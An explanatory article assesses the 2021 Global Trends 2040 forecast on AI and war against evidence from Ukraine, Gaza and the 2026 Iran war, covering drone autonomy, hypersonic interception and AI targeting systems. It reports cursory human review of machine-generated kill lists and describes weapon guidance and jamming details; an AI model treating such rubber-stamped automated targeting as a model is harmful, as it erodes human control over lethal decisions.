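# The Global Trends 2040 forecast that AI and autonomy would change the character of war

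## What the 2021 report predicted about war

The National Intelligence Council (NIC), which writes the US intelligence community's long-range and joint assessments, published *Global Trends 2040* (2021) as a public forecast of the world two decades ahead. The NIC is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's 18 intelligence agencies and offices. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), a typical NIC assessment goes to policymakers in classified form and may be anything from one page on some aspect of the Ukraine war to a months-long study of a rival's nuclear forces.

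From 1997 the National Intelligence Council (NIC) published an edition of Global Trends every four years, intended for a new administration drawing up its security strategy. The seventh edition came out in March 2021. The NIC's Strategic Futures Group wrote it after several years of workshops and commissioned studies. The NIC thanked the CIA, the State Department, the RAND Corporation and the British defence ministry's futures centre, among many others, for their help. In the foreword, the group explained that the report gave only the NIC's perspective and did not represent the views of the whole intelligence community or US policy.

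The report discusses war between states in a few pages, mainly in a passage headed "Changing Character of Conflict" in the *International* chapter. The NIC followed it with a longer companion paper, *The Future of the Battlefield*, in April 2021. In that paper, the NIC assumed that wars would still start for the old reasons, such as resources, ideology and the pursuit of power, and asked how the fighting would change.

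### Terms

Military writers distinguish war's nature, organised violence for political ends, which stays the same, from its character (the weapons, methods and speed), which keeps changing. The forecast concerns only war's character. Its claims about escalation are narrower because they apply to "interstate kinetic conflict", which the NIC defined as direct fighting between the forces of two or more adversaries in which at least one side suffers substantial casualties or damage. This definition excludes cyberattacks without such fighting, as well as a state's campaign against an insurgent group.

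The kill chain is the sequence of finding a target, identifying it, deciding to attack, striking it and checking the result. Militaries can use software at several of these steps. An AI decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or options for a human who approves the strike. Terminal guidance steers a drone over the last stretch to a target that a human has already chosen. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. A hypersonic weapon is a missile that flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way, which makes its path hard to predict and the missile hard to intercept.

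### The separate claims

The NIC made its predictions in dense paragraphs, with a different level of confidence in almost every clause. The paragraphs contain eleven separate claims. The claims about seekers and hiders and about autonomous weapons come from the companion paper, and the rest come from the report's international chapter.

| Claim | The NIC's hedge | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons gain accuracy, speed, range and destructive power | "will" | next 20 years |
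| Some advanced weapons reach smaller states and non-state groups | "likely" | next 20 years |
| Combat becomes more deadly, but not necessarily more decisive | "likely", then "potentially" | "over time" |
| Expensive systems lose their effect as a long war uses them up | "may" | none; requires a long, large war between major powers |
| Sensors favour those who seek over those who hide | "may" | by 2040 |
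| Interstate wars escalate faster and with less warning | "likely" | no date of its own |
| Pressure grows to delegate or automate some decisions | "likely" | no date of its own |
| Many militaries struggle to make sense of their data without AI | "most likely" | by 2040 |
| Better sensors and weapons help against insurgents without settling the conflict | "will" help, "may not" suffice | no date of its own |
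| Treaties and norms lag behind the technology | already "lagging"; new agreements "most likely" harder | present and future |
| Autonomous weapons choose and attack their own targets | "possible", "could" | by 2040 |

The claim about expensive systems is based on high-end equipment being slow to replace and armies firing precision munitions faster than factories make them. The NIC made this claim about a war between major powers, so a war between a major power and a smaller neighbour tests it only by analogy. The NIC used submarines, which have long depended on stealth, as its example of how hiding could become harder. Cheaper undersea sensors combined with commercial computing power could make them easier to find.

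The phrase "not necessarily more decisive" is vague, since it fits both a quick victory and a stalemate. The NIC went further in its companion paper, writing that wars involving great or medium powers could be extremely violent from the first hours and yet long and inconclusive, because leaders who believe they hold a winning technology have often been wrong. It also suggested that weaker states might benefit, since many small, cheap drones may serve a country that only wants to defend its own territory just as well as large, expensive ones that can fly far and stay up for hours.

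The NIC's reasons for the lag in treaties apply to AI in particular. Governments disagree about definitions, the same technology has civilian uses, and private companies, often international ones, build much of it. The NIC also said that a crisis that exposed the dangers of unrestrained development might give states an incentive to agree on rules.

### From sensors and speed to escalation

The most consequential part of the forecast is the argument that technical progress could lead to a war nobody had decided on. Cheap sensors and software that sifts their data let each side find the other's forces almost as they move. Long-range precision weapons can then hit whatever the sensors find, and hypersonic missiles can do so very quickly. In the companion paper, the NIC added that an attacker with such weapons would mostly not have to move forces into position beforehand. Intelligence services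 watch for those movements, so the defender would have less warning before an attack and less time to respond once it began.

A government in that position has minutes to make a decision that used to take hours or days, and it has more data than its staff can read. Both problems push it to pass authority down to local commanders, let software make part of the decision, or at least rely on software to interpret the data. Attacks on satellites and computer networks make both problems harder to manage, because they damage the systems the government uses to find out what is happening.

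Fear might also lead leaders to fire first in a crisis. If hypersonic missiles are as hard to stop as most people assume, they are ideal for a first strike, and they are also the weapons a country would least want to lose to one. Leaders would have to guess at their opponent's limits, because many countries have no clear doctrine for their newer weapons, and deniable attacks by hackers or private military companies blur the line between peace and war. The NIC concluded that the greater speed was likely to raise the risk of miscalculation, or of "inadvertent escalation to full-scale war".

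Each step is plausible, but the NIC supported some better than others. It compared a devastating opening blow to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, which killed more than 2,400 Americans and made the United States fight on where another country might have given in. It cited no case of automated decisions leading to unintended war. Pressure to automate also need not lead to automation, because a government can instead disperse its forces or build in spare systems so that it doesn't have to act at once. The NIC recommended something close to this when it wrote that countries able to disperse their assets and build in redundancy would be better placed. However, it counted shorter decision-making as an advantage in the same sentence, even though this creates the danger of unintended war.

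A chart in *Global Trends 2040* lists "AI decisionmaking" and the faster pace of warfare among the factors that make a major-power war more likely. It also lists factors that make one less likely: leaders' fear of ruinous damage and of escalation they could not control, and nuclear arsenals that keep deterrence intact.

### The doubts the NIC stated itself

The NIC acknowledged in its companion paper that such forecasts can go badly wrong. Many new weapons had been acclaimed and then made little difference, while others, most notably gunpowder, had transformed war. The paper gave the example of an observer in 1919, who could easily have predicted that the next great war would involve aircraft, tanks and submarines, because the last one had. It would have been harder to foresee how each army would use them and which would prevail.

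The NIC was more sceptical about AI than the headline forecast suggests. It wrote that machine-learning systems do well at tightly bounded tasks but go wrong when the input is confusing or unexpected, as it often is in combat. It imagined autonomous weapons that become overwhelmed and shut down, wander off or begin attacking their own side. In the report's *Technology* chapter, it expected opponents to try to cause such failures with "counter-AI techniques" designed to confuse an enemy's software. In the same chapter, it also wrote without qualification that AI "will confer strong advantages" on countries that build it into their forces. The two positions are compatible, but either one alone would give a different impression of the forecast.

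### Why the forecast is hard to score

The NIC attached no numbers to these predictions, although a scale was available. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive that governs US intelligence analysis, gives "likely" a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent. The scale does not include "may", "could", "possible" or a bare "will". The contents page of *Global Trends 2040* lists no key to its probability words, so it is unclear whether the report follows the scale. It may not, since a former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that very few of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the framework. If the scale does apply, 20 to 45 per cent of the claims marked "likely" should turn out to be wrong, so a single failure would prove little.

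The NIC wrote that speed would heighten the risk of an unintended war, but it did not predict such a war, so neither ten years of peace nor a single accident would show whether it was right. Better evidence would be whether warning times shrink and whether governments hand decisions to machines.

The long horizon is another problem. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, in a passage reprinted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), noted that most experts barely beat chance at predicting events five years ahead. They doubted that anyone could do much better over fifteen or twenty years, and asked the NIC for explicit probabilities that others could test. The 1997 edition made a checkable prediction that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, which came true only after the forecasters' own government had invaded the country. The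 Washington Times (2012) faulted the January 2001 edition, published eight months before the September 11 attacks, for mentioning neither al-Qaeda nor the possibility of a terrorist attack on American soil.

The NIC describes Global Trends 2040 as a way to help policymakers prepare for a range of futures, not "a specific prediction of the world in 2040". That description fits the five scenarios at the end of the report better than the passage on war, which says plainly that certain things will happen or are likely to. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that looked for long-range forecasts it could grade, found that vague wording can make a forecast impossible to judge afterwards. The war passage is loosely worded, but readers can still check whether most of its claims got the direction of change right, which is a lower standard than accuracy.

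### What anyone could already see in March 2021

Much of what Global Trends 2040 forecast about war was already plain when it appeared, as the NIC's own examples show, and it earns no credit for predicting that part. In the autumn of 2016, as US special forces fought to retake the Iraqi city of Mosul from the Islamic State group, at least a dozen armed drones attacked them with grenades and home-made bombs. In 2019 a combined strike by drones and cruise missiles, which the NIC attributed to Iran, hit oil plants in Saudi Arabia and briefly shut down more than 5 per cent of world production. By then an insurgent group could already attack from the air, and a middle power could strike precisely at long range.

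In autumn 2020, before the report came out, Azerbaijan used Turkish armed drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target, to destroy Armenian tanks and air defences in the Nagorno-Karabakh war. Azerbaijan won in 44 days, which is a reason not to read the report's phrase "not necessarily more decisive" as a prediction of stalemate. In 2017 the Pentagon had set up Project Maven to pick out objects in drone video with machine learning, because its analysts could not watch all the footage. The US military was therefore already working on the assumption that it needed AI to make sense of sensor data four years before the NIC published its forecast.

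The general ideas were not new either. A 2016 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, had called the spread of "smart, small, and cheap weapons" perhaps the most important change in the character of war. The NIC's previous edition, *Global Trends Paradox of Progress*, had warned of precision weapons, cyberattacks and robotic systems aimed at infrastructure.

The claims about better weapons, their spread to smaller actors and the lag in treaties therefore largely extended existing trends. Global Trends 2040 went beyond the recent evidence in predicting that wars would escalate faster, that governments would come under pressure to automate decisions, that hiding would become harder, and that autonomous weapons might choose their own targets. The same was true of its prediction that a long war would run down costly arsenals, since the wars of 2016 to 2020 had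 not tested any major power's stocks in that way.

### The end of the series

The NIC will not publish a 2025 edition, which would have shown how its view changed. On August 20, 2025, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a reorganisation that, according to ODNI (2025), would shrink her office by more than 40 per cent. It abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which had already drafted the next report. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, the group had neglected its purpose and pushed a partisan agenda, and the draft violated professional standards to promote views that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". ODNI identified no passage that did so. Its standards forbid analysts to shape their work around a policy preference, but disagreeing with a president's priorities does not by itself break that rule. Without seeing the draft,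 outsiders cannot judge whether it did.

Critics rejected the charge. Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer, argued in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that hardly any other intelligence product was further removed from current policy disputes, since the reports looked fifteen to twenty years ahead and proposed no solutions. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, also denied any political agenda, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Former officials suspected that the real obstacle was what the group had written about climate change. *US Intelligence Community’s 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change* (Sikorsky, 2026) quotes Erin Sikorsky and two co-authors, who argued more broadly that the government was destroying its capacity to analyse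 future trends, including artificial intelligence.

The NIC itself survived, and in March 2026 it helped prepare ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), a public report to Congress. The report has a section on AI but deals mainly with threats in the coming year.

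## Drones, sensors and hypersonic missiles in the Ukraine war

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, eleven months after the NIC published its forecast. The war is the largest test so far of what the NIC expected from drones, sensors and fast missiles. Most of the figures come from Ukraine's government or from companies that sell the weapons, so the direction of a trend is usually more reliable than its exact size.

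### Production, strikes and casualties

Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The paper draws on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers. Ukraine's Defence Ministry put the 2025 figure at more than 4 million and aims for more than 7 million in 2026, according to *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026).

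Officials have also given higher numbers for 2026, but these measure capacity and planned purchases. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, in *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026), put factory capacity at more than 8 million a year for first-person-view (FPV) drones alone, which are small craft that a pilot steers into a target using a video feed. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported a budget of about 30 billion euros to buy 9 million drones. According to TechRadar, independent analysts expect actual output of 5 or 6 million.

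In mid-2026, Bondar and Matt Mande estimated in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that drones fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at more than 95 per cent (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026).

Drones' share of casualties can differ from their share of strikes, since a strike may miss or hit an empty vehicle. AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reports that Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, attributed 70 to 80 per cent of deaths and injuries on both sides to drones. Ukraine's security council credited FPV drones alone with over 60 per cent of Russian losses in 2025. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, gave the highest estimate, up to 90 per cent of Russian casualties.

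Two official counts allow a rough check of the share of Russian losses caused by drones. Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian drones increased Russian military losses in July*, reported the Defence Ministry's monthly totals of Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded by drone units, which add up to about 151,700 for February to June 2026. Ukraine's General Staff estimated nearly 164,000 Russian losses from all causes over the same five months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold*. These figures put the drone share above 90 per cent. That is probably too high, because the two bodies may count losses differently and because drones film their own strikes, which makes their victims easier to verify than those of shells.

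### Finding targets near the front

Ukrainian forces connect their sensors and weapons through Delta, battlefield software that began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers. According to CSIS, Delta combines video from reconnaissance drones with commercial satellite images, acoustic sensors, data on radio signals, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Units see the same information, stream live video to one another and check whose drone is where. This shortens the kill chain because those who find a target no longer have to describe it to those who will attack it. Another drone can then film the result, and the Defence Ministry uses Delta to verify strikes.

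The acoustic network Zvook is cheap, at about $500 per station, and covers roughly 20,000 square kilometres. It recognises drones by their sound at up to 4.8 kilometres and passes the detection to Delta within 12 seconds, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. These are the manufacturer's figures, and the 12 seconds cover only detection. A commander still has to decide whether to attack, and a single FPV strike takes three to six people.

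Anyone who moves near the front now risks attack. Ukraine's deputy defence minister Sergiy Boyev described a strike zone up to 20 kilometres deep, which the ministry wants to extend to 100 kilometres, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). Russia has also attacked Ukrainian supply lines. Ukrainian soldiers said in July 2025 that Russian drones were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, forcing troops to carry supplies in on foot, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group.

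This supports the NIC's claim that sensors may favour those searching over those hiding, at least on land and close to the front. Soldiers have still found ways to hide, using decoys and camouflage, and Russia has replaced massed assaults with infiltration by small groups. There has been no comparable test in this war for submarines, the NIC's own example.

The system also depends on satellite links that Ukraine does not own. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, disrupted crews hunting Russian drones. Kryzhanivska wrote that after three days, every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed.

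### Autonomy, function by function

Navigation without GPS matters most on long flights, because jammers cover a belt about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border. On some Ukrainian long-range drones, an onboard computer works out the drone's position by comparing the camera view with stored satellite images and terrain data. A route may have more than 1,000 waypoints. An operator can still steer the final approach. One described steering a Lyutyi, the drone reportedly behind up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian refineries, into a target over 1,250 kilometres away.

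Target recognition software picks out vehicles, guns or people in a drone's video. According to CSIS, its range has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in good conditions. Fog, darkness and new camouflage can defeat it, so developers keep retraining their models. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, which helps to tell them apart. However, recognising an object is much easier than judging whether attacking it would be lawful.

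Terminal guidance software uses one algorithm to track the target the pilot has locked on to and another to fly the drone. Russian jammers around valuable equipment typically reach only 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on from farther away no longer needs its radio link when it enters the jammed area. A drone guided this way will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

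When Bondar wrote the first CSIS study, drone swarming had been tried only in small experiments. Drones in a swarm share information and divide up the work without a human directing each one, so flying many drones at once is not enough to make a swarm.

In 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian aerial drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry and that its defenders had surrendered. In a similar attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, operators steered the machines remotely. Such unmanned attacks keep soldiers out of the line of fire, but they do not by themselves show that autonomous software made any decision to attack.

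### What terminal guidance is worth

Autonomous navigation raises the hit rate from 10 to 20 per cent to 70 to 80 per cent, according to Bondar's interviewees. These are field reports, partly from companies that sell the modules. Nobody ran a controlled trial, and units may use the modules on easier targets or in better weather. The gain is also smaller for highly skilled pilots, whose hit rate is 30 to 50 per cent according to the same study. Software would improve their results by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.7.

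If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of a hit, a unit needs on average 1/*p* drones per hit, so the average cost per hit is the price of a drone and any guidance module, divided by *p*. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a drone price of $500, and CSIS puts one guidance module at $50 to $100.

| Final approach | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
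|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot | 10–20% | 5–10 | $2,500–5,000 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | $1,000–1,700 |
| Guidance module | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 | $690–860 |

The modules make economic sense even if the interviewees exaggerated. A $100 module raises the price of a $500 drone by a fifth, so it pays for itself once it raises the hit rate by a fifth, for example from 15 to 18 per cent. The required gain is smaller for a more expensive drone. The calculation leaves out installation and the pilot's time. It also treats attempts as independent, although one jammer can defeat every unguided drone sent at the same target.

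Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of that year's production. No comparable figure for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. By mid-2026 CSIS called target recognition and navigation assistance routine in Ukraine, which suggests the share has risen, but "routine" could mean 5 per cent of drones or 50 per cent. Russia uses the technology too, and Ukrainian forces first shot down AI-equipped Molniya strike drones in late June 2026, according to Militarnyi's *From FPV Drones to Ballistic Missiles* (2026).

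### Has a drone chosen whom to kill?

Terminal guidance alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon system, but Russia's V2U may qualify as one. Bondar and Mande call the V2U "fully autonomous" and write that Russia is already fielding such systems, yet they also write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy".

The two statements are consistent only if they refer to different standards. Bondar and Mande use "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a drone receives a goal and then plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and decides how to strike it. A drone that searches an area its operators have chosen and attacks whatever it recognises would not meet that standard, but it would still select and engage targets by itself. However, they do not draw this distinction for the V2U or describe a strike in which it chose the target, so it is plausible but unproven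 that the V2U selects its own targets.

The other candidate is a Ukrainian trial reportedly held near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) recounts the claim that ten drones cut their radio links, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without further human input. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer with a professional interest in the technology, and became public only in June 2026. Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially fields no such weapons. The claim would be hard to confirm because drones without a data link may leave no video or operator's log.

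Some reports use "autonomous" more loosely. In *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (The Straits Times, 2026), Cory Alpert wrote that Hornet drones had struck targets in Mariupol without human intervention, after someone programmed them to lock on to targets. This description could equally apply to terminal guidance.

Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that the fully autonomous battlefield had not yet arrived, but that one with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones was plausible within a few years. Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026). The NIC said only that fully autonomous weapons were possible by 2040. One confirmed case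 would bear that out, and if McAuliffe is right, the NIC's timing would look too cautious.

### The combat record of hypersonic missiles

Russia has fired three types of missile at Ukraine that are commonly called hypersonic. The Kinzhal is an air-launched ballistic missile, and the Zircon is a cruise missile designed to attack ships. The Oreshnik is an intermediate-range ballistic missile with several warheads. It is fast enough to count as hypersonic, but it fits the definition less well because its path is largely ballistic.

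Ukraine shot down 40 Kinzhals in the first three years of the full-scale war, according to the air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat, cited in Ukrinform's *Ukraine downs almost 100 ballistic missiles, 40 Kinzhals since invasion*. Only the American Patriot system could shoot them down. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, reported that Ukraine has also used a jamming system called Lima to send Kinzhals far off course. Russia began using the Zircon regularly only in February 2026, and fired eight in one night in early June.

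Interception rates for hypersonic missiles alone are not available. The nearest substitute is the rate for ballistic missiles as a group, mostly Iskander-Ms. The analyst Marcus Welsch tracks this rate for the foundation, and Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine’s “counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%* quotes his figure for December 2025. The June 2026 figure comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted nearly 90% of aerial threats during large-scale attacks* and covers only large attacks.

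| Month | Ballistic missiles intercepted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about 25% | Unmanned Airspace |
| January 2026 | nearly 40% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| February 2026 | 30% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| April 2026 | 17% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| May 2026 | 26% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| June 2026 | 40% | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |

Even these figures are uncertain. According to RBC-Ukraine, the Defence Ministry listed ten Iskander-M or similar missiles and two Kinzhals among those destroyed in May. That would be only about 13 per cent of the 92 launches Welsch counted in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*.

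The interception rate depends on ammunition as well as missile speed. The foundation linked April's fall to a shortage of Patriot interceptors after the war with Iran. Russia has also changed its tactics, and by August 2026 its Iskander-Ms and Kinzhals were diving more steeply at the end of their flight, which makes them harder to hit. In May Ukraine stopped 91.5 per cent of long-range drones and 78 per cent of cruise missiles, both of which are slower, so the NIC was right that fast missiles are hard to intercept. Fast missiles also give far less warning. But Russia achieves this mostly with an established type of ballistic missile, which it fires in growing numbers.

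Russia has used the Oreshnik in three attacks, on Dnipro in November 2024, Lviv in January 2026 and Bila Tserkva in May 2026. The Kyiv Independent reported that the missile carried dummy warheads and did minimal damage each time, but according to OSW, a Polish research centre, accounts of the Lviv strike range from minor damage to the destruction of an underground part of the plant. The analysts Konrad Muzyka and Pavel Podvig told RFE/RL that they saw the strikes mainly as signalling. Russia fired a missile designed for nuclear warheads three times without setting off the wider war that the NIC feared. This is weak evidence about a crisis between two nuclear powers, because each side would then have to fear for its own arsenal.

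### New character or adaptation?

Scholars disagree about how much drones have changed war. Michael Horowitz argued in *Battles of Precise Mass* (2024) that armies once had to choose between many crude weapons and a few accurate ones, but that cheap electronics and software now let them have many accurate ones. Stephen Biddle of Columbia University saw more continuity. In *Back in the Trenches* (2023), he compared losses in Ukraine with those of the world wars and argued that results still depended on how well troops dispersed, took cover and worked together. Antonio Calcara and four co-authors had similarly described drones in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) as the latest stage of an old contest between hiding and finding.

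Biddle and Calcara's group both wrote before Ukraine was building drones by the million, and drones' share of casualties and the 20-kilometre strike zone support Horowitz's view. Infiltration tactics and the rapid spread of interceptor drones, however, fit the continuity view. The two sides are partly answering different questions. The NIC's forecast was about weapons, methods and speed, and all three have changed in Ukraine. Biddle's argument is more about whether new weapons can decide a war without skilled troops.

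The drone figures alone do not establish that the war has become "more deadly". Russian casualties did not keep rising with the number of drones. According to Euromaidan Press, they rose from 253,000 in 2023 to 430,000 in 2024, then fell to 418,000 in 2025, with about 360,000 projected for 2026. The wounded may be less likely to survive, because drones make evacuation dangerous. ArmyInform's *Russia loses more than it mobilizes* (2026) cites a study in which the dead made up 56 per cent of Russian losses by late 2025, compared with about a quarter historically. But Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, estimated 110,000 dead among 416,550 Russian losses in 2025, or 26 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the study's figure.

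The evidence for "not necessarily more decisive" is stronger. Russia took 31 to 34 per cent more territory in 2025 than in 2024, but its advance slowed in 2026 and its casualties per square kilometre rose 3.5-fold. Russia would need another year and a half to take the rest of the northern Donbas, even on a generous estimate of its pace. Latvian intelligence concluded that drones make the fighting more dynamic locally but reduce the chance of a strategic breakthrough. According to Fortune (2026), ISW judged in spring 2026 that new Ukrainian drones had shifted the battlefield advantage to Ukraine, but this has not decided the war either.

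The NIC underrated cheap drones relative to expensive systems, at least in emphasis. Its companion paper allowed that many small drones might serve a weaker defender well, but its argument about escalation centred on hypersonic missiles, which have mattered much less than drones in Ukraine. It was right about the strain on costly arsenals. According to Just Security, Ukraine used about 700 advanced Patriot interceptors in four winter months, more than the roughly 600 that Lockheed Martin had built in the previous year. A Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500 and a Patriot missile more than $3 million, but the Sting can replace the Patriot only against drones, so Ukraine still has to wait for Patriots to defend against ballistic missiles.

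## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine, software mostly helps a drone reach a target that a person has already picked. In Gaza and Iran, the Israeli and US militaries used software earlier in the kill chain, to propose whom or what to attack. The National Intelligence Council had written in its companion paper that AI could support human decisions or act as "a decisionmaking engine itself". In both militaries a person still approves each strike, so these are formally decision-support systems, though how much the approval means depends on how closely that person checks.

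The evidence is thinner than the coverage suggests. It consists mainly of testimony from unnamed Israeli officers in the case of Gaza, and mainly of official praise of AI's speed in the case of Iran, along with leaks about an inquiry the Pentagon has not published.

### From surveillance data to a strike

Accounts of the Israeli and US systems describe much the same sequence, though no single program necessarily covers all of it.

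1. The military collects data, such as phone locations, satellite images, drone video and informants' reports.
2. Software combines these feeds, so that an analyst can see everything about one person or place together.
3. Software compares people or sites with known targets and scores or ranks them.
4. Officers choose a cut-off, and everything above it goes onto a list of proposed targets.
5. Analysts review the proposals, sometimes with military lawyers, and a commander approves or rejects the strike.
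6. Planning software suggests which weapon to use and which targets to attack first.

Human approval comes in the fifth step, but the cut-off also matters. Lowering it adds names to the list, and the evidence against those people is weaker than the evidence against those already on it.

### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed most of what the public knows about the systems used in Gaza. In late 2023 they described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. It could generate dozens of targets in a day, according to Common Dreams. A former intelligence officer told the outlets that it worked like "a mass assassination factory".

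Lavender proposes people as targets. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in the same outlets in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' accounts, Lavender scores Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, and it listed up to 37,000 people.

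Where's Daddy tracks people whom Lavender has already marked as suspected militants and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families. The military then frequently bombed the house, in many cases with unguided bombs. According to Abraham's investigation, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the person was sometimes no longer there when the bomb fell because officers had not checked again.

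Human Rights Watch (2024) examined these three systems and a fourth, which uses mobile phone mast signals to monitor whether residents have left an area. Its researchers could study the fourth more directly because data on Gaza's residents had appeared online, apparently by mistake. They warned that phone location alone is not accurate enough to direct a strike.

Early in the war, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One of Abraham's sources, quoted in Longreads (2024), described the human reviewer as a "rubber stamp" who normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers also said that the military accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, and several times accepted more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander.

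The Israeli military replied that its systems are merely tools for analysts, who must verify each target independently. This and the officers' account could both be true, because staff under pressure may reduce a required independent check to a formality. Records of how long each review took and how many proposals the reviewers rejected would help settle the matter, but the military has not published any.

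### What a 10 per cent error rate means

Abraham's sources said Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The military reportedly got this figure by checking a random sample of several hundred names by hand. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on it by mistake.

That number is somewhat uncertain because it comes from a sample. If the sample had 300 names, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The true figure could be higher still if officers later lowered the cut-off, or if the staff who checked the sample counted people with only loose ties to Hamas as correct identifications.

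A system can seem very accurate and still make this many mistakes. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, nearly all of them civilians, so 3,700 wrong names are about one civilian in 600. Wrongly marking one in 300 would double the number.

A 20-second check would catch few of these errors. Confirming that the target is male removes women marked by mistake, but even if women made up half of the errors, 1,850 men would still be wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take about 12,300 hours, or roughly three working weeks for 100 analysts. A large military could assign that many analysts, so the short checks look more like a choice than a necessity.

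The 3,700 figure is the number of people wrongly listed, not the number killed. The military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and a strike on a correctly identified militant at home could still kill family and neighbours.

The war in Gaza tests the NIC's claim that better technology would help against insurgents without necessarily settling the conflict, because it was not a war between states. The targeting systems clearly gave the Israeli military more targets. It is less clear whether they identified militants better, since there is no comparable error rate for lists that analysts drew up by hand. The NIC's caution about decisive results has held up well. Hamas still had armed men in Gaza when a ceasefire took effect in October 2025, after two years of war.

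### Maven in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 was between states and involved AI on a larger scale than the war in Gaza. The main US system was the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. Maven lets staff plan a strike in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). It suggests targets, helps rank them and accounts for fuel and munitions. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that senior US officials said they had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Israeli military also used Maven, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

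Language models had a supporting role. Anthropic's Claude summarised documents for Maven and helped identify points of interest, but it did not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026). The US government stated in a federal lawsuit that it had used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, for strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*). The government was defending Musk's data centre at the time, so it had a reason to stress the model's usefulness.

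According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and a little over 400 a day for the rest of the month.

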